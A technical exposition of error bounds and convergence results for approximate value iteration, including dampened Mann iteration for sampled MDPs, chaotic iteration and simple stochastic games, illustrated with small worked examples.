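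Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved this bound for groups that do not overlap, and gave an example that attains it. In *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Li and Bertsekas (2026) extend it to soft aggregation, where a state may take its value from several groups. D then covers all states that take any part of their value from the same group. The extension requires every state used to compute a group's value to take part of its own value from that group.

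Their counterexample shows why. Each of two states loops to itself, with a reward of 0 per step in the first and 1 in the second, so with γ = 0.9 the returns are 0 and 10. Each state has its own group, but the groups are crossed, so each state receives the value computed from the other. Because the states don't share a group, D = 0 and the bound would imply an exact result, but the values come out as 5.26 and 4.74.

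The condition holds if each state takes even a tiny share of its value from its own group. But each state then takes value from both groups, so D = 10 and the bound is 100, although no return exceeds 10. Li and Bertsekas acknowledge that their bound can be quite poor, because it depends on which weights are positive and not on how large they are.

### An error in every update

Other fits may have no such structure. Suppose we know only that each update is wrong by at most ε in any state, so that vₖ₊₁ = f(vₖ) + eₖ₊₁ with ‖eₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ε. Each update shrinks the existing error by the factor γ and adds at most ε. Summing the geometric series gives

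‖vₖ − v*‖ ≤ γᵏ‖v₀ − v*‖ + ε(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

In the long run the error is therefore at most ε/(1 − γ). The error converges to this bound for a single state with true value 0 and update x ↦ γx + ε. The bound does not apply to the least-squares example because the fitting error there has no fixed limit. In state 1 it is 0.8γ|w|, which grows with |w|.

The values matter mainly because the agent will act on them. Let v be within δ of v*, and let π be greedy at v. Then

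v* = f(v*) ≤ f(v) + γδ = f_π(v) + γδ ≤ f_π(v*) + 2γδ.

So choosing the action that π prescribes once, and acting optimally afterwards, costs at most 2γδ. But π may repeat the mistake at every step, and the total loss can reach 2γδ/(1 − γ). With δ = ε/(1 − γ), the loss is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the value error is at most 1 and the loss at most 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second bound is uninformative, because returns lie between 0 and 100 and the loss therefore can't exceed 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, every update would have to be accurate to about 0.00005.

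### The loss bound is tight

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that the constant in this bound cannot be improved. Its example, which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had used for policy iteration, is a chain of states 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 leads back to itself with reward 0. From any other state i, the agent can move to i − 1 with reward 0 or stay with reward −2ε(γ − γⁱ)/(1 − γ). Moving is always optimal, so the optimal return from every state is 0.

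Value iteration starts at these correct values. Update k adds an error of −ε in state k, +ε in state k + 1 and 0 elsewhere. With each update, the underestimate and the overestimate just ahead of it move one state up the chain and grow. After k updates, the value of state k is too low and that of state k + 1 is too high, both by ε(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). In state k + 1, these two errors exactly offset the penalty for staying, so staying looks as good as moving. A greedy policy may therefore stay there forever.

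With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the penalty approaches 1.98 per step as k grows, and the loss approaches 198. A loss that large is possible because rewards in this example range from −1.98 to 0.

The example depends on errors that keep changing from one update to the next. If the iteration converges to some v, the error of an update tends to v − f(v), and the bound from the machine-repair problem applies. The greedy policy at v then loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times ‖f(v) − v‖. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) notes this improvement by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With our numbers, the bound on the loss falls from 198 to 1.98 if the residual is at most 0.01. Aggregation always converges, but a small D does not ensure a small residual. The loss can still reach 2γD/(1 − γ)², as it does in an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

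### Policies that change over time

An agent can avoid most of the loss without any better values. Value iteration produces a greedy policy in each update, and the usual practice is to keep only the last one, πₖ. Scherrer and Lesner keep the last m of them. The agent uses πₖ for its first step, πₖ₋₁ for its second and so on back to πₖ₋ₘ₊₁, and then starts again with πₖ. In the long run the loss is at most

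2γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)).

For m = 1 this is the old bound. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls from 198 to about 21 for m = 10 and about 3.1 for m = 100, and it approaches 1.98 as m grows. This requires storing m policies in memory.

The method works because vₖ is built from one step of πₖ, then one of πₖ₋₁, and so on. It is therefore a good estimate of the return from using the policies in that order, rather than from following πₖ for ever. In the chain, the newest policy may make the agent stay in the state that the errors have just reached. The previous policy makes that mistake only in the state one lower, so the agent moves on at the second step and incurs the penalty once instead of at every step.

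A discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, so it is surprising that policies that do change are easier to compute well. In *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, Lesner and Scherrer (2013) extend the improved guarantee to a family of algorithms that includes value iteration and policy iteration. They construct a deterministic MDP to show that the extended guarantee is also tight.

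### Without discounting, errors add up

For γ = 1, f is only non-expansive, so an update need not shrink the existing error. After n updates, the errors can add up to nε. In the loop where exiting from A gives reward 2, if every update is too high by ε in both states, the iteration goes from the correct values (2, 2) to (2 + ε, 2 + ε), (2 + 2ε, 2 + 2ε) and so on. With ε = 0.01, it reaches (12, 12) after 1,000 updates. Applying f does not reduce the error, because all these vectors are fixpoints of f.

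Underestimates do less harm here. If every update is too low by ε, the exit keeps the value of A at 2 − ε, and the value of B converges to 2 − 2ε.

An error of ε in every update has the same effect as an extra reward of ε in every step. The resulting error in the values is therefore at most ε times the longest expected number of remaining steps. For the wearing machine, this bound is 4ε when new and 3ε when old. With discount factor γ, interpreted as a chance 1 − γ of stopping after each step, the bound is ε/(1 − γ), as before. In an end component the bound is infinite, so even a small error of fixed size leaves no guarantee for the total reward. Convergence is possible only if the errors shrink, for example because the number of samples grows.

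The average reward is less sensitive to these errors. They contribute at most nε after n updates, and the estimated gain divides the total by n, so they change it by at most ε.

### Are these bounds too pessimistic?

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy suspected that real applications rarely come near the worst case, and regarded such bounds as a minimum requirement for a sound method. One reason is that the supremum metric counts a shift common to all states as error, even though such a shift leaves the greedy policy unchanged, as with the repairable machine. Scherrer (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, therefore states the loss bound in terms of the span of the errors. If ε now denotes this span, the loss is at most γε/(1 − γ)², and a simple chain shows that this bound is also tight.

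The supremum metric also measures only the largest error, regardless of how many states have it, whereas least squares makes the error small on average. In 2007, Rémi Munos proved a loss bound that uses average errors, and *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* restates it. Given a probability distribution ν over the states, let C be the smallest number such that no action leads to any state s′ with probability above C · ν(s′). We can then replace the largest error ε in the loss bound with C times the average error under ν, or with √C times the root mean square error under ν.

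Suppose there are a million states, ν is uniform, and the fit is wrong by 1 in a single state and exact elsewhere. The largest error is 1, but the average is 10⁻⁶. If no action leads to any one state with probability above 10⁻⁵, then C = 10 and the effective error is only 10⁻⁵. For γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss falls from 19,800 to about 0.2. But if some action leads to a single state with certainty, C is a million and the effective error is 1 again. Averaging therefore helps when transitions are spread over many states, but in this example it gains nothing if they are deterministic.

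Munos's bound keeps the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) for aggregation by weighting the states in each group by how often the resulting policy visits them. The loss per step, averaged over these visits, is then at most γD. With equal weights, the worst case is 2γD/(1 − γ) per step. For γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the two figures are 0.0099 and 1.98.

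However, the weights now depend on the policy, the policy on the values, and the values on the weights. There may be no solution that satisfies all three, and even a sensible algorithm can fail to converge. Gordon gives an example where an agent chooses between two paths whose later steps cost 1 and 2 but share one stored value. When the lower-cost path looks better, the agent takes it more often and the shared value falls. When the other looks better, the value rises. Because the value is shared, neither path looks better for long, and the value oscillates forever. Van Roy shows that a solution always exists if the agent chooses its actions with a little randomness, but leaves open whether the algorithm finds it.

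Larger problems can diverge too. Lizotte describes a problem from Boyan and Moore in which an agent crosses a 21 × 21 grid and receives a penalty of 0.5 per step until it reaches a corner. A linear function of the two coordinates can represent the true values exactly, but value iteration with least squares still diverges. Value iteration converges with Lizotte's restricted fit, and the greedy policy is good.

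*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares exact dynamic programming with many methods from the wider family that learns values from sampled transitions. On problems small enough for both, the exact method generally did as well or better. These comparisons mix fitting errors with sampling noise, so they do not measure how much the bounds for fitted value iteration overstate the error. Rawat also warns that the approximate methods can converge to suboptimal policies without any sign that something is wrong.

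A small residual at the sampled states does not guarantee accurate values. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, the values (99, 100) satisfy the Bellman equation exactly in state 1, so a program that checks only that state would find no error, although both true values are 0. Rawat reports a problem about when to replace an engine in which the Bellman error is zero but the value error is large. Even so, the survey describes approximation as worthwhile where exact dynamic programming is impossible, as in Tetris, which has 10⁶¹ states.

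## A process known only from samples: reaching the least fixpoint by dampening

In the loop from the earlier sections, an agent in state A can exit or move to B for zero reward, and from B it can only go back to A. Suppose exiting gives a reward of either 4 or 0, each with probability ½, for a mean of 2. The agent knows the two possible rewards but has to estimate their probabilities from repeated trials. If three of the first four exits gave 4, the estimated mean is 3, and two updates of value iteration raise the values from (0, 0) to (3, 3). With more trials the estimate falls towards 2, but the values stay at 3, because (3, 3) is also a fixpoint of the correct operator.

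The number of successful exits minus half the number of trials behaves like a symmetric random walk, which is positive infinitely often with probability 1. So if the agent updates its values after every trial, some estimate will exceed 2, and value iteration will end up too high with probability 1.

Many reinforcement-learning programs update values while they are still learning the probabilities. Dyna-Q, for example, repeatedly samples the process, improves its model and moves its values a fraction of the way to the newly computed ones. The n-th update uses an operator fₙ built from the current estimates, and fₙ approaches the true Bellman operator f only in the limit.

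With discounting, old errors shrink geometrically, so the total error tends to 0 if the errors of the individual updates tend to 0. Baldan and colleagues extend this result to power contractions in their 2025 paper, so it also covers undiscounted processes that are certain to terminate. In an end component, however, old errors need not shrink.

### Least fixpoints can jump

One might hope that solving a sufficiently accurate approximate problem would give nearly the right answer. A state that reaches a goal worth 1 with probability 1/n, and otherwise stays where it is, has the operator

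fₙ(x) = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)x.

For every n, the agent eventually reaches the goal, so the only fixpoint of fₙ is 1. In the limit, the state never changes, so the operator is f(x) = x and its least fixpoint is 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, fₙ and f differ by at most 1/n, but their least fixpoints always differ by 1. The least fixpoint is therefore not a continuous function of the operator.

The approximations may not have a finite fixpoint. If an agent stays in one state forever and we estimate its reward per step as 1/n, the operator is x ↦ x + 1/n and the estimated return is infinite, although the true reward may be 0.

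The loop's least fixpoints do converge to the right answer, because an exit worth r gives both states the value r. The error comes from old values that the iteration keeps. In one dimension, for example, the operators fₙ(x) = max(x, 1/n) have least fixpoints 1/n, which tend to 0, but a value that has reached 1/n never decreases.

### Starting again from zero

The obvious way to discard old values is to restart from zero with each new operator. This works in the loop, since two updates with the current estimate r give (r, r). In the example with the jump, it works only if we stop early enough. Applying fₙ n times gives 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. If we apply it only √n times, rounded down, the results tend to the correct value, 0. For n = 10,000, 100 applications give about 0.01.

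In general, the errors can add up, so after m applications of fₖ the result is within m‖fₖ − f‖ of fᵐ(0). So m has to grow to bring fᵐ(0) close to μf, but more slowly than 1/‖fₖ − f‖ to keep this error small. To choose m, we need to know how accurate fₖ is.

Restarting also takes much more computation. If the k-th run uses k applications, 1,000 runs take 500,500 applications, while an iteration that continues from its previous values takes 1,000. Each run relies entirely on the latest estimates, so one poor set spoils the result. An agent that has to act before a run finishes also has no up-to-date values.

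### Dampened Mann iteration

The method that Baldan and colleagues propose keeps the old values but lowers them slightly at each step:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − βₙ)(xₙ + αₙ(fₙ(xₙ) − xₙ))

The learning rate αₙ determines how far the values move towards fₙ(xₙ). (The 2025 paper uses α for the weight of the old value, so its α is 1 − α here.) The factor 1 − βₙ then dampens the result. The idea comes from a 2005 paper by Tae-Hwa Kim and Hong-Kun Xu, who considered only exactly known maps, in spaces with a smoother geometry than that of the supremum metric.

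A learning rate without dampening is not enough. In the loop with an exit worth exactly 2, moving halfway each time from (5, 0) gives (3.5, 2.5) and then (3, 3). This stops the oscillation of plain value iteration but leaves the values too high.

The dampening has to satisfy two conditions. First, βₙ must tend to 0. With a constant β and α = 1, we would iterate (1 − β)f, which discounts every reward, including the immediate one. For β = 0.1, the loop would converge to (1.8, 1.62) instead of (2, 2).

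Second, the sum of all βₙ must be infinite. For f(x) = x, each step multiplies the value by 1 − βₙ, and the product of these factors tends to 0 only if the βₙ sum to infinity. With βₙ = 1/n², starting at n = 2, the product tends to ½, so an initial value of 5 never falls below 2.5. The sequence βₙ = 1/n satisfies both conditions.

We run the exact loop with αₙ = 1 and βₙ = 1/n, starting from (5, 5) at n = 10. While both values are above 2, the exit has no effect, and each update only multiplies the values by 1 − 1/n. The product of these factors telescopes, so both values are 45/(n − 1). They drop below 2 at n = 24. From then on, the exit is the better action in A, and it keeps the values from shrinking toward 0.

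| n | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 3.214 | 3.214 |
| 23 | 2.045 | 2.045 |
| 24 | 1.957 | 1.957 |
| 25 | 1.917 | 1.875 |
| 26 | 1.920 | 1.840 |
| 100 | 1.980 | 1.960 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 1.996 |

From n = 26 onward, the values are exactly 2 − 2/(n − 1) and 2 − 4/(n − 1). Both approach 2 from below because every update takes a small fraction off a value that is already correct or too low.

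With αₙ = 1, the scheme becomes xₙ₊₁ = βₙ · 0 + (1 − βₙ)fₙ(xₙ), which is Halpern iteration with zero as its anchor. Because the anchor is zero rather than the starting vector, the iteration does not get stuck at (5, 5).

The method is slower than value iteration from zero, which solves the exact loop in two updates. It also takes longer to correct errors that arise late. For example, a value of 3 at n = 1,000 does not fall below 2 until n = 1,500. For the rarely moving state, with f(x) = (1 − p)x + p/2, the dampened values fall short of ½ by about 1/(2pn) once n is much larger than 1/p. With p = 10⁻⁶, reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 500 million updates, compared with 6.2 million for plain value iteration. The shortfall is large because the dampening acts at each of the million steps the process takes on average before it moves.

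### Why the values reach the least fixpoint

Suppose f is known exactly, is monotone and non-expansive, and has a finite fixpoint. The proof is simplest for αₙ = 1. We compare the iteration xₙ, which may start anywhere, with a second iteration yₙ that uses the same βₙ but starts at zero.

The second iteration never exceeds μf, because if yₙ ≤ μf, then f(yₙ) ≤ f(μf) = μf by monotonicity, and dampening only lowers the result. At each step, f does not increase the distance between the two iterations, and dampening multiplies it by 1 − βₙ. The product of these factors tends to 0, so the distance does too, and we only need to show that yₙ tends to μf.

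Let M be the largest entry of μf. Each dampening step subtracts at most βₙM from any state's value. Because f is monotone and non-expansive, this loss does not grow in later updates. After k updates from step m, therefore,

yₘ₊ₖ ≥ fᵏ(yₘ) − M(βₘ + … + βₘ₊ₖ₋₁) ≥ fᵏ(0) − M(βₘ + … + βₘ₊ₖ₋₁).

As m grows with k fixed, the bracket tends to 0 because the individual βₙ do, so in the long run yₙ cannot stay below fᵏ(0) by any fixed amount. This holds for every k, and fᵏ(0) increases to μf by Kleene's theorem.

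For a constant learning rate α, the same proof works with (1 − α)x + αf(x) in place of f(x), since this map has the same fixpoints and is also monotone and non-expansive.

The proof also gives error bounds if we know how fast fᵏ(0) approaches μf. In the loop, f²(0) is already (2, 2) and M = 2, so the iteration from zero is too low by at most 2/(n − 2) + 2/(n − 1). This is close to the actual shortfall in B, which is 4/(n − 1). But for most undiscounted processes, we don't know how fast fᵏ(0) approaches μf, as the section on stopping showed.

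### Approximations that improve too slowly

When fₙ only tends to f, half of the result still holds. If the iterates are bounded, they do not stay below μf by any fixed amount in the long run, however slowly the estimates improve. They may, however, stay above μf.

Baldan and colleagues prove that this does not happen under any of the following conditions:

- f is a power contraction, the iterates are bounded and αₙ tends to 1. The dampening is then unnecessary, since f itself removes old errors.
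- The operators fₙ only increase or only decrease with n, and their least fixpoints tend to μf. In the decreasing case, an iteration that kept using fₘ would stay above the actual one and converge to μfₘ. So the limit is at most μfₘ for every m, and hence at most μf.
- The errors ‖fₙ − f‖ have a finite sum. From some step on, all later errors together add less than any given amount, and the dampening gradually removes the effect of the earlier ones.

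In one dimension, the iterates converge to μf if μfₙ tends to μf. With two states, they may not. Let f(x, y) = (y, x), with all values between 0 and 1. In every odd-numbered step, let fₙ also subtract 2/n from the first result and add 2/n to the second, cutting off at 0 and 1. The least fixpoints of the fₙ tend to (0, 0), the least fixpoint of f. But with αₙ = 1 and βₙ = 1/(n + 1), starting from (0, 1) at n = 1, the iterates end up alternating between vectors close to (1, 0) and vectors close to (0, 1). After the first step, the subtraction applies only to a value that is already 0, while the addition restores what dampening has removed from the other value.

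The third condition rules out the example with the jump, because ‖fₙ − f‖ = 1/n and the harmonic series diverges. With αₙ = 1, βₙ = 1/n and x₁ = 0, the iteration gives 0, 0, ¼, ⅓, ⅜ and so on. For n ≥ 2, xₙ = (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), which tends to ½ instead of 0. At value x, the estimated chance of reaching the goal raises the value by about (1 − x)/n and the dampening lowers it by about x/n, so the two effects balance at x = ½.

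If we use f_{n²} in the n-th step instead, the errors are 1/n², their sum is finite, and the values tend to 0. When the operators come from samples, this means collecting many more samples between updates.

### Smaller learning rates

Another remedy is to use a smaller learning rate, which reduces the error. With a constant learning rate α, the error raises the value by only α(1 − x)/n, while the dampening still removes x/n, so the iteration tends to α/(1 + α). For α = 0.1, this limit is 1/11, or about 0.09. A learning rate that tends to 0 can remove the error.

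Baldan and colleagues (2026) prove that the iteration converges to μf if βₙ/αₙ tends to 0 and the sum of αₙ‖fₙ − f‖ is finite. In the example, we can take βₙ = 1/n and αₙ = 1/√n. The weighted errors are then 1/n^1.5, and their sum is finite. The value still falls slowly, to about 0.02 after 10,000 steps.

The dampening must shrink faster than the learning rate. If f(x) = 1 and αₙ = βₙ = 1/n, each update raises the value x by about (1 − x)/n and dampening lowers it by about x/n. The iteration again tends to ½, although f is known exactly and its only fixpoint is 1.

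The earlier proof does not cover learning rates that tend to 0, because k updates may then achieve much less than k applications of f. The 2026 proof instead raises a lower bound on the iterates towards μf in small steps. Suppose the iterates eventually stay above some vector t with t ≤ f(t), and f(t) is larger than t in some state s. Updates in s raise values near t(s) by about αₙ times the difference f(t)(s) − t(s), while the dampening lowers them by at most a constant times βₙ. Since βₙ/αₙ tends to 0, the increase eventually exceeds the reduction, and the iterates stay above a slightly larger vector. Repeating this argument, and taking limits where necessary, leads to μf.

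For any sequence fₙ that converges uniformly to f, there are suitable αₙ and βₙ. But to choose them we need some idea of how fast the errors shrink. For a single transition probability, estimated from n independent samples, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2ε²n).

In the 2025 paper, Baldan and colleagues attribute this bound to Bernstein, but it is usually called Hoeffding's inequality. They use it to choose how many samples to take before each update. They pick error limits γᵢ and failure probabilities δᵢ that both have finite sums, and sample until the i-th operator is within γᵢ of f with probability at least 1 − δᵢ. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many errors exceed their limits. The errors then have a finite sum, so the iteration converges to μf.

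This can take a very large number of samples. Suppose the error of the operator equals the error in one estimated probability. With γᵢ = δᵢ = 1/i², the bound requires about 26,500 samples by the tenth update and 495 million by the hundredth. The 2026 theorem allows larger errors. With αᵢ = 1/√i and βᵢ = 1/i, we can take γᵢ = 1/i^0.6, because αᵢγᵢ = 1/i^1.1 still has a finite sum. The hundredth update then needs only 1,244 samples, though each update moves the values less.

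### Why sampled MDPs need no speed condition

For MDPs, even this much control over the samples is unnecessary. Suppose the agent keeps trying every action in every state and uses the observed frequencies as its estimates. The sampling errors are typically of order 1/√n, so their sum is infinite, and the operators do not change monotonically. Baldan and colleagues prove that dampened iteration still converges to the optimal return with probability 1, from any start, if the returns are finite and αₙ tends to 1. The 2026 paper extends this to all learning rates for which βₙ/αₙ tends to 0, and to infinite returns.

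If an action cannot lead from s to s′, no sample contains that transition, so its estimated probability is 0 from the beginning. Since every possible transition eventually appears, after finitely many samples the estimated process has exactly the same possible transitions as the true one, and the same end components.

This excludes the jump of the least fixpoint from 1 to 0. Each operator fₙ(x) = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)x contains a transition to the goal that is missing in the limit, and sampling a state that always returns to itself cannot produce such a transition.

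Once the possible transitions are fixed, the least fixpoint does depend continuously on the probabilities. Under a given policy, the possible transitions alone determine the states from which the agent can never collect anything, and these states have value 0. If we hold them at 0 and the policy's return is finite, the policy's operator is a power contraction and its fixpoint varies continuously. The optimal return is the largest return of finitely many policies, so it varies continuously too.

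The swapping example shows that convergence of the least fixpoints is not enough. For the loop, we can complete the proof with a comparison. For any ε > 0, the estimated mean of the exit eventually stays at or below 2 + ε. From then on, the iteration stays below one that always uses 2 + ε, which converges to (2 + ε, 2 + ε) because its operator does not change. Since ε can be as small as we like, the original iteration cannot stay above (2, 2).

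In the 2026 paper, Baldan and colleagues construct a similar upper bound for every MDP. They replace each action with several possible outcomes by versions that each shift a little probability to one of those outcomes, and they raise positive rewards slightly. For any small sampling errors, the best version is worth at least as much as the action with its estimated probabilities. The enlarged MDP has the same possible transitions as the original, so its return approaches the true return as the shifts shrink. The 2025 proof relies on merging end components, but the algorithm never has to find them.

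The guarantee depends on how we estimate the probabilities. Statisticians often add a small count to every conceivable outcome to avoid estimates of 0. If we do this for a state that never changes and estimate its chance of reaching the goal as 1/(n + 2) after n samples, the iteration with αₙ = 1 and βₙ = 1/n tends to ½ again.

The theorem also doesn't bound the number of samples needed. The rarely moving state moves once in a million steps on average, so it usually takes hundreds of thousands of samples to see it move, and until then its estimated return is 0. After the first move, the estimate is 1 if the move led to the goal and 0 if it led to failure. Estimating the true value of ½ with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 moves, which require about 2.5 billion samples.

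### Experiments on random processes

Baldan and colleagues compared dampened iteration with restarts on 100 random MDPs with 50 states each, scaled to have a value of 1. Half of the MDPs offered no choice of action. In each half, 25 MDPs had five maximal end components and 25 had none.

On average, value iteration with restarts was slightly more accurate, but not significantly so. Its errors varied more, with spikes whenever the current estimates were poor. Dampened iteration reduced this variation because its values combine the results of many updates.

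In a separate test of running time, on processes with 6 to 50 states, 1,000 dampened steps took about as long as a single run of value iteration on the last estimated process. Restarting every 100 steps took much longer, and restarting every 50 steps took longer still. If the run at step n uses n updates, restarting every 100 steps requires 5,500 updates over the 1,000 steps, and restarting every 50 steps requires 10,500.

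So dampening does little to speed up a program that only needs one answer at the end, and is more useful to an agent that needs current values throughout. The comparison of errors also left out slow processes, since Baldan and colleagues kept only MDPs on which exact value iteration stopped within 1,000 updates. Dampening does especially badly on processes like the rarely moving state, and the test does not show how restarts would compare on them.

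### No stopping rule, and methods that have one

Dampened iteration produces a convergent sequence but gives no way to tell how close an iterate is to the limit. If the operator is exact and iteration starts at zero, every iterate is a lower bound on the return, whereas an iterate computed with sampled operators may be too high or too low. Baldan and colleagues leave guarantees of the form "with probability p, the error is below ε" to future work.

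No stopping rule can work from samples alone. Even if an agent has seen a state lead back to itself a million times, the state may still have an exit with probability 10⁻⁷, and that exit may lead to a goal worth 1. To exclude this, we need extra information, such as a lower bound on all positive transition probabilities.

Brázdil and colleagues use such information to obtain upper and lower bounds that hold with high probability. If the process remains in some region for long enough, their algorithm treats the region as a probable end component and merges its states. The algorithm stores only a fixed number of values for each state and action, and its main purpose is to prove that such guarantees are possible. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger calculate in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) that the original 2014 version would need more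 than a billion steps before its first update, even in a toy example that depends on a single coin toss.

Their own method estimates the transition probabilities and subtracts a margin from each. With n samples and an error tolerance δ for each transition, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), again by Hoeffding's inequality. The reduced probabilities add up to less than 1, and the method assigns the missing probability the value 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper bound.

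In the same loop, suppose the exit leads to a goal or a failure with probability ½ each. After 500 trials of the exit, half of them successful, the margin for δ = 0.1 is 0.048, so the probability of success by exiting lies between 0.452 and 0.548. But the upper bounds of A and B are still 1, because each state takes its upper bound from the other.

The method therefore checks whether A and B form an end component. If every positive probability is at least p, the chance of missing another outcome of an action in n trials is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = ½, four trials of each free move are enough for δ = 0.1, but with p = 10⁻⁶ it takes 2.3 million. The method then "deflates" the end component by lowering the upper bounds of A and B to that of the best exit, here 0.548. Deflating does in one step what dampening does gradually, but it requires knowing p and searching for end components. The upper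 bound can also be wrong if the agent has overlooked a rare exit, whereas dampened values rise again once the exit turns up in the samples.

Ashok and colleagues' algorithm gives an interval whenever it is stopped. The interval contains the true value with the chosen probability, though it may be wide. They ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 11 MDPs from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. Given only a lower bound on the transition probabilities, it produced intervals narrower than 0.1 for five of the models, but for two the interval still ran from 0 to 1. Given also the number of possible successors of each action, it produced intervals narrower than 0.01 for all 11. For a consensus protocol with 272 states, this extra information reduced the width from 0.171 to 0.009.

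## Updating one state at a time, and games with two players

Consider a chain of 100 states in which each state leads to the next with reward 0, and leaving the last state gives a reward of 1. Value iteration starting from zero values moves this reward back by one state per update, so it takes 100 updates of 100 states each, or 10,000 calculations of a single value, most of which change nothing. If we instead update one state at a time, starting at the end of the chain and using each new value at once, 100 calculations are enough. Updating the states in the opposite order gains nothing, because each pass still moves the reward back by only one state.

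Chaotic iteration, or asynchronous iteration, updates only some of the states at each step, often just one, in any order. Baldan and colleagues point out that updating every state at each step can be impractical for models with thousands of states, and that a program may instead update mainly the states it visits most often in simulated runs.

### Any order works from zero

Suppose we know f and start from zero. If x ≤ μf, then f(x)(s) ≤ f(μf)(s) = μf(s), so no update can lift a state above μf. The values also never fall, because x ≤ f(x) holds at the start and every update preserves it. An update raises x(s) to f(x)(s) and leaves the other values unchanged, so the new vector x′ satisfies x ≤ x′ ≤ f(x). By monotonicity, f(x) ≤ f(x′), and therefore x′ ≤ f(x′).

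A round ends once we have updated every state at least once since the previous round ended. After the first round the values are at least f(0), after the second at least f²(0), and so on. By Kleene's theorem the values converge to μf as long as we keep returning to every state, even if the rounds get longer and longer.

With discounting, the values converge to the solution from any starting point. If every value is within d of the solution, updating a state brings its value within γd, so after k rounds the error is at most γᵏd. The same argument works for undiscounted processes that are certain to terminate, using the weighted metric from the example of the machine that wears out.

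In an end component, the update order can change the result. Take the loop where exiting from A gives 2 and B leads back to A, and start with A at 5 and B at 0. If we update A first, its value drops to max(2, 0) = 2, then B's value becomes 2, and both are correct. If we update B first, its value becomes 5, and both states keep that value forever.

### Dampening one state at a time

Dampening removed such overestimates when we updated all states together. For chaotic iteration, each state needs its own learning rate and its own dampening:

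xₙ₊₁(s) = (1 − βₙ(s)) · (xₙ(s) + αₙ(s)(f(xₙ)(s) − xₙ(s)))

Setting αₙ(s) = βₙ(s) = 0 leaves state s unchanged in step n. Here the rates of a state may return to 0 infinitely often. The 2025 theory of Baldan and colleagues did not allow this, because it required the learning rates to tend to a positive limit.

One might expect it to be enough that each state's dampening tends to 0 and has an infinite sum. An example from Baldan and colleagues shows that it is not. Two states each copy the larger of their two values, so f(x, y) = (max(x, y), max(x, y)), and the least fixpoint is (0, 0). All learning rates are 1. In even-numbered steps the dampening is 1/(n + 2) for the first state and only 1/(n + 2)² for the second, and in odd-numbered steps it is the other way round. Starting from (1, 1) at n = 0, the iteration gives

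(½, ¾), (⅔, ½), (½, ⅝), (⅗, ½), …

The strongly dampened state always drops to exactly ½, but the other state keeps nearly all of the larger value, and the first state copies it back in the next step. After n steps the larger value is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), so both values tend to ½.

The remedy is a fairness condition. Divide the steps into consecutive blocks so that each block updates every state at least once. Let ℓₖ(s) be the last step in block k that updates s. For some such division, the weakest of these last dampenings must have an infinite sum:

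Σₖ minₛ β(s) at step ℓₖ(s) = ∞

Only the last update in a block counts, because an earlier reduction may disappear when the state later copies a higher value from a neighbour. In the example every step updates both states, so both last updates fall in the same step, where the weaker dampening is 1/(n + 2)². The sum is finite however we choose the blocks.

Suppose f is monotone and non-expansive, the fairness condition holds, and βₙ(s)/αₙ(s) tends to 0 in every state. Baldan and colleagues prove that the iteration then converges to μf from every start. As before, we compare it with a second iteration that has the same parameters but starts at zero and so stays below μf. Let D be the distance between the two at the start of a block. No step increases this distance, and the last update of a state s in the block leaves a difference of at most (1 − β)D in that state, where β is the dampening at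 that update. If β_min is the smallest of these dampenings over all states, the distance at the end of the block is at most (1 − β_min)D. The product of these factors over successive blocks tends to 0, so the distance does too, which rules out a limit above μf.

To rule out a limit below μf, the proof raises a lower bound on the iterates one state at a time, as in the previous section. Even after infinitely many increases, the bound may converge to a vector below μf. The proof then continues from a vector close to that limit, accepting slightly lower entries in some states for a larger increase in another, so that the sum of the entries always increases. A strictly increasing family of real numbers indexed by ordinals is countable, so the process must end, and it can end only at μf.

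If all states share one decreasing sequence βₙ, it is enough that its values at the ends of the rounds have an infinite sum. With βₙ = 1/n, this holds whenever the rounds have bounded length. In the example with the two copying states, we could instead update the second state only at n = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the first at all other steps. If the values start at (1, 1) at n = 2, both then tend to about 0.385. Dampening thus requires more regular updates than plain iteration from zero does.

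Choosing states at random updates them regularly enough. For d states, a round, in which every state is updated at least once, takes d(1 + ½ + … + 1/d) updates on average, or about 120 for 30 states. Baldan and colleagues advance a state's α and β only when that state is chosen, and show that the iteration then converges to μf with probability 1.

### An opponent who minimises

In a simple stochastic game, the agent controls some states and an opponent controls the others. The agent tries to maximise the expected total reward and the opponent tries to minimise it, so the Bellman operator takes the maximum over actions in the agent's states, as before, and the minimum in the opponent's states. Such games can model a controller in an unpredictable environment.

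For example, let the agent control states A and C. It can leave the game from A with a reward of 2 or from C with a reward of 6, or it can move from either state to B for nothing. The opponent controls B and has to send the agent back to A or C. The operator is

f(v)(A) = max(2, v(B)), f(v)(B) = min(v(A), v(C)), f(v)(C) = max(6, v(B)).

With values listed in the order A, B, C, value iteration from zero gives (2, 0, 6) and then (2, 2, 6), where it stays. From B, the opponent sends the agent to A, where the agent can do no better than leave with 2. But (b, b, max(6, b)) is a fixpoint for every b ≥ 2.

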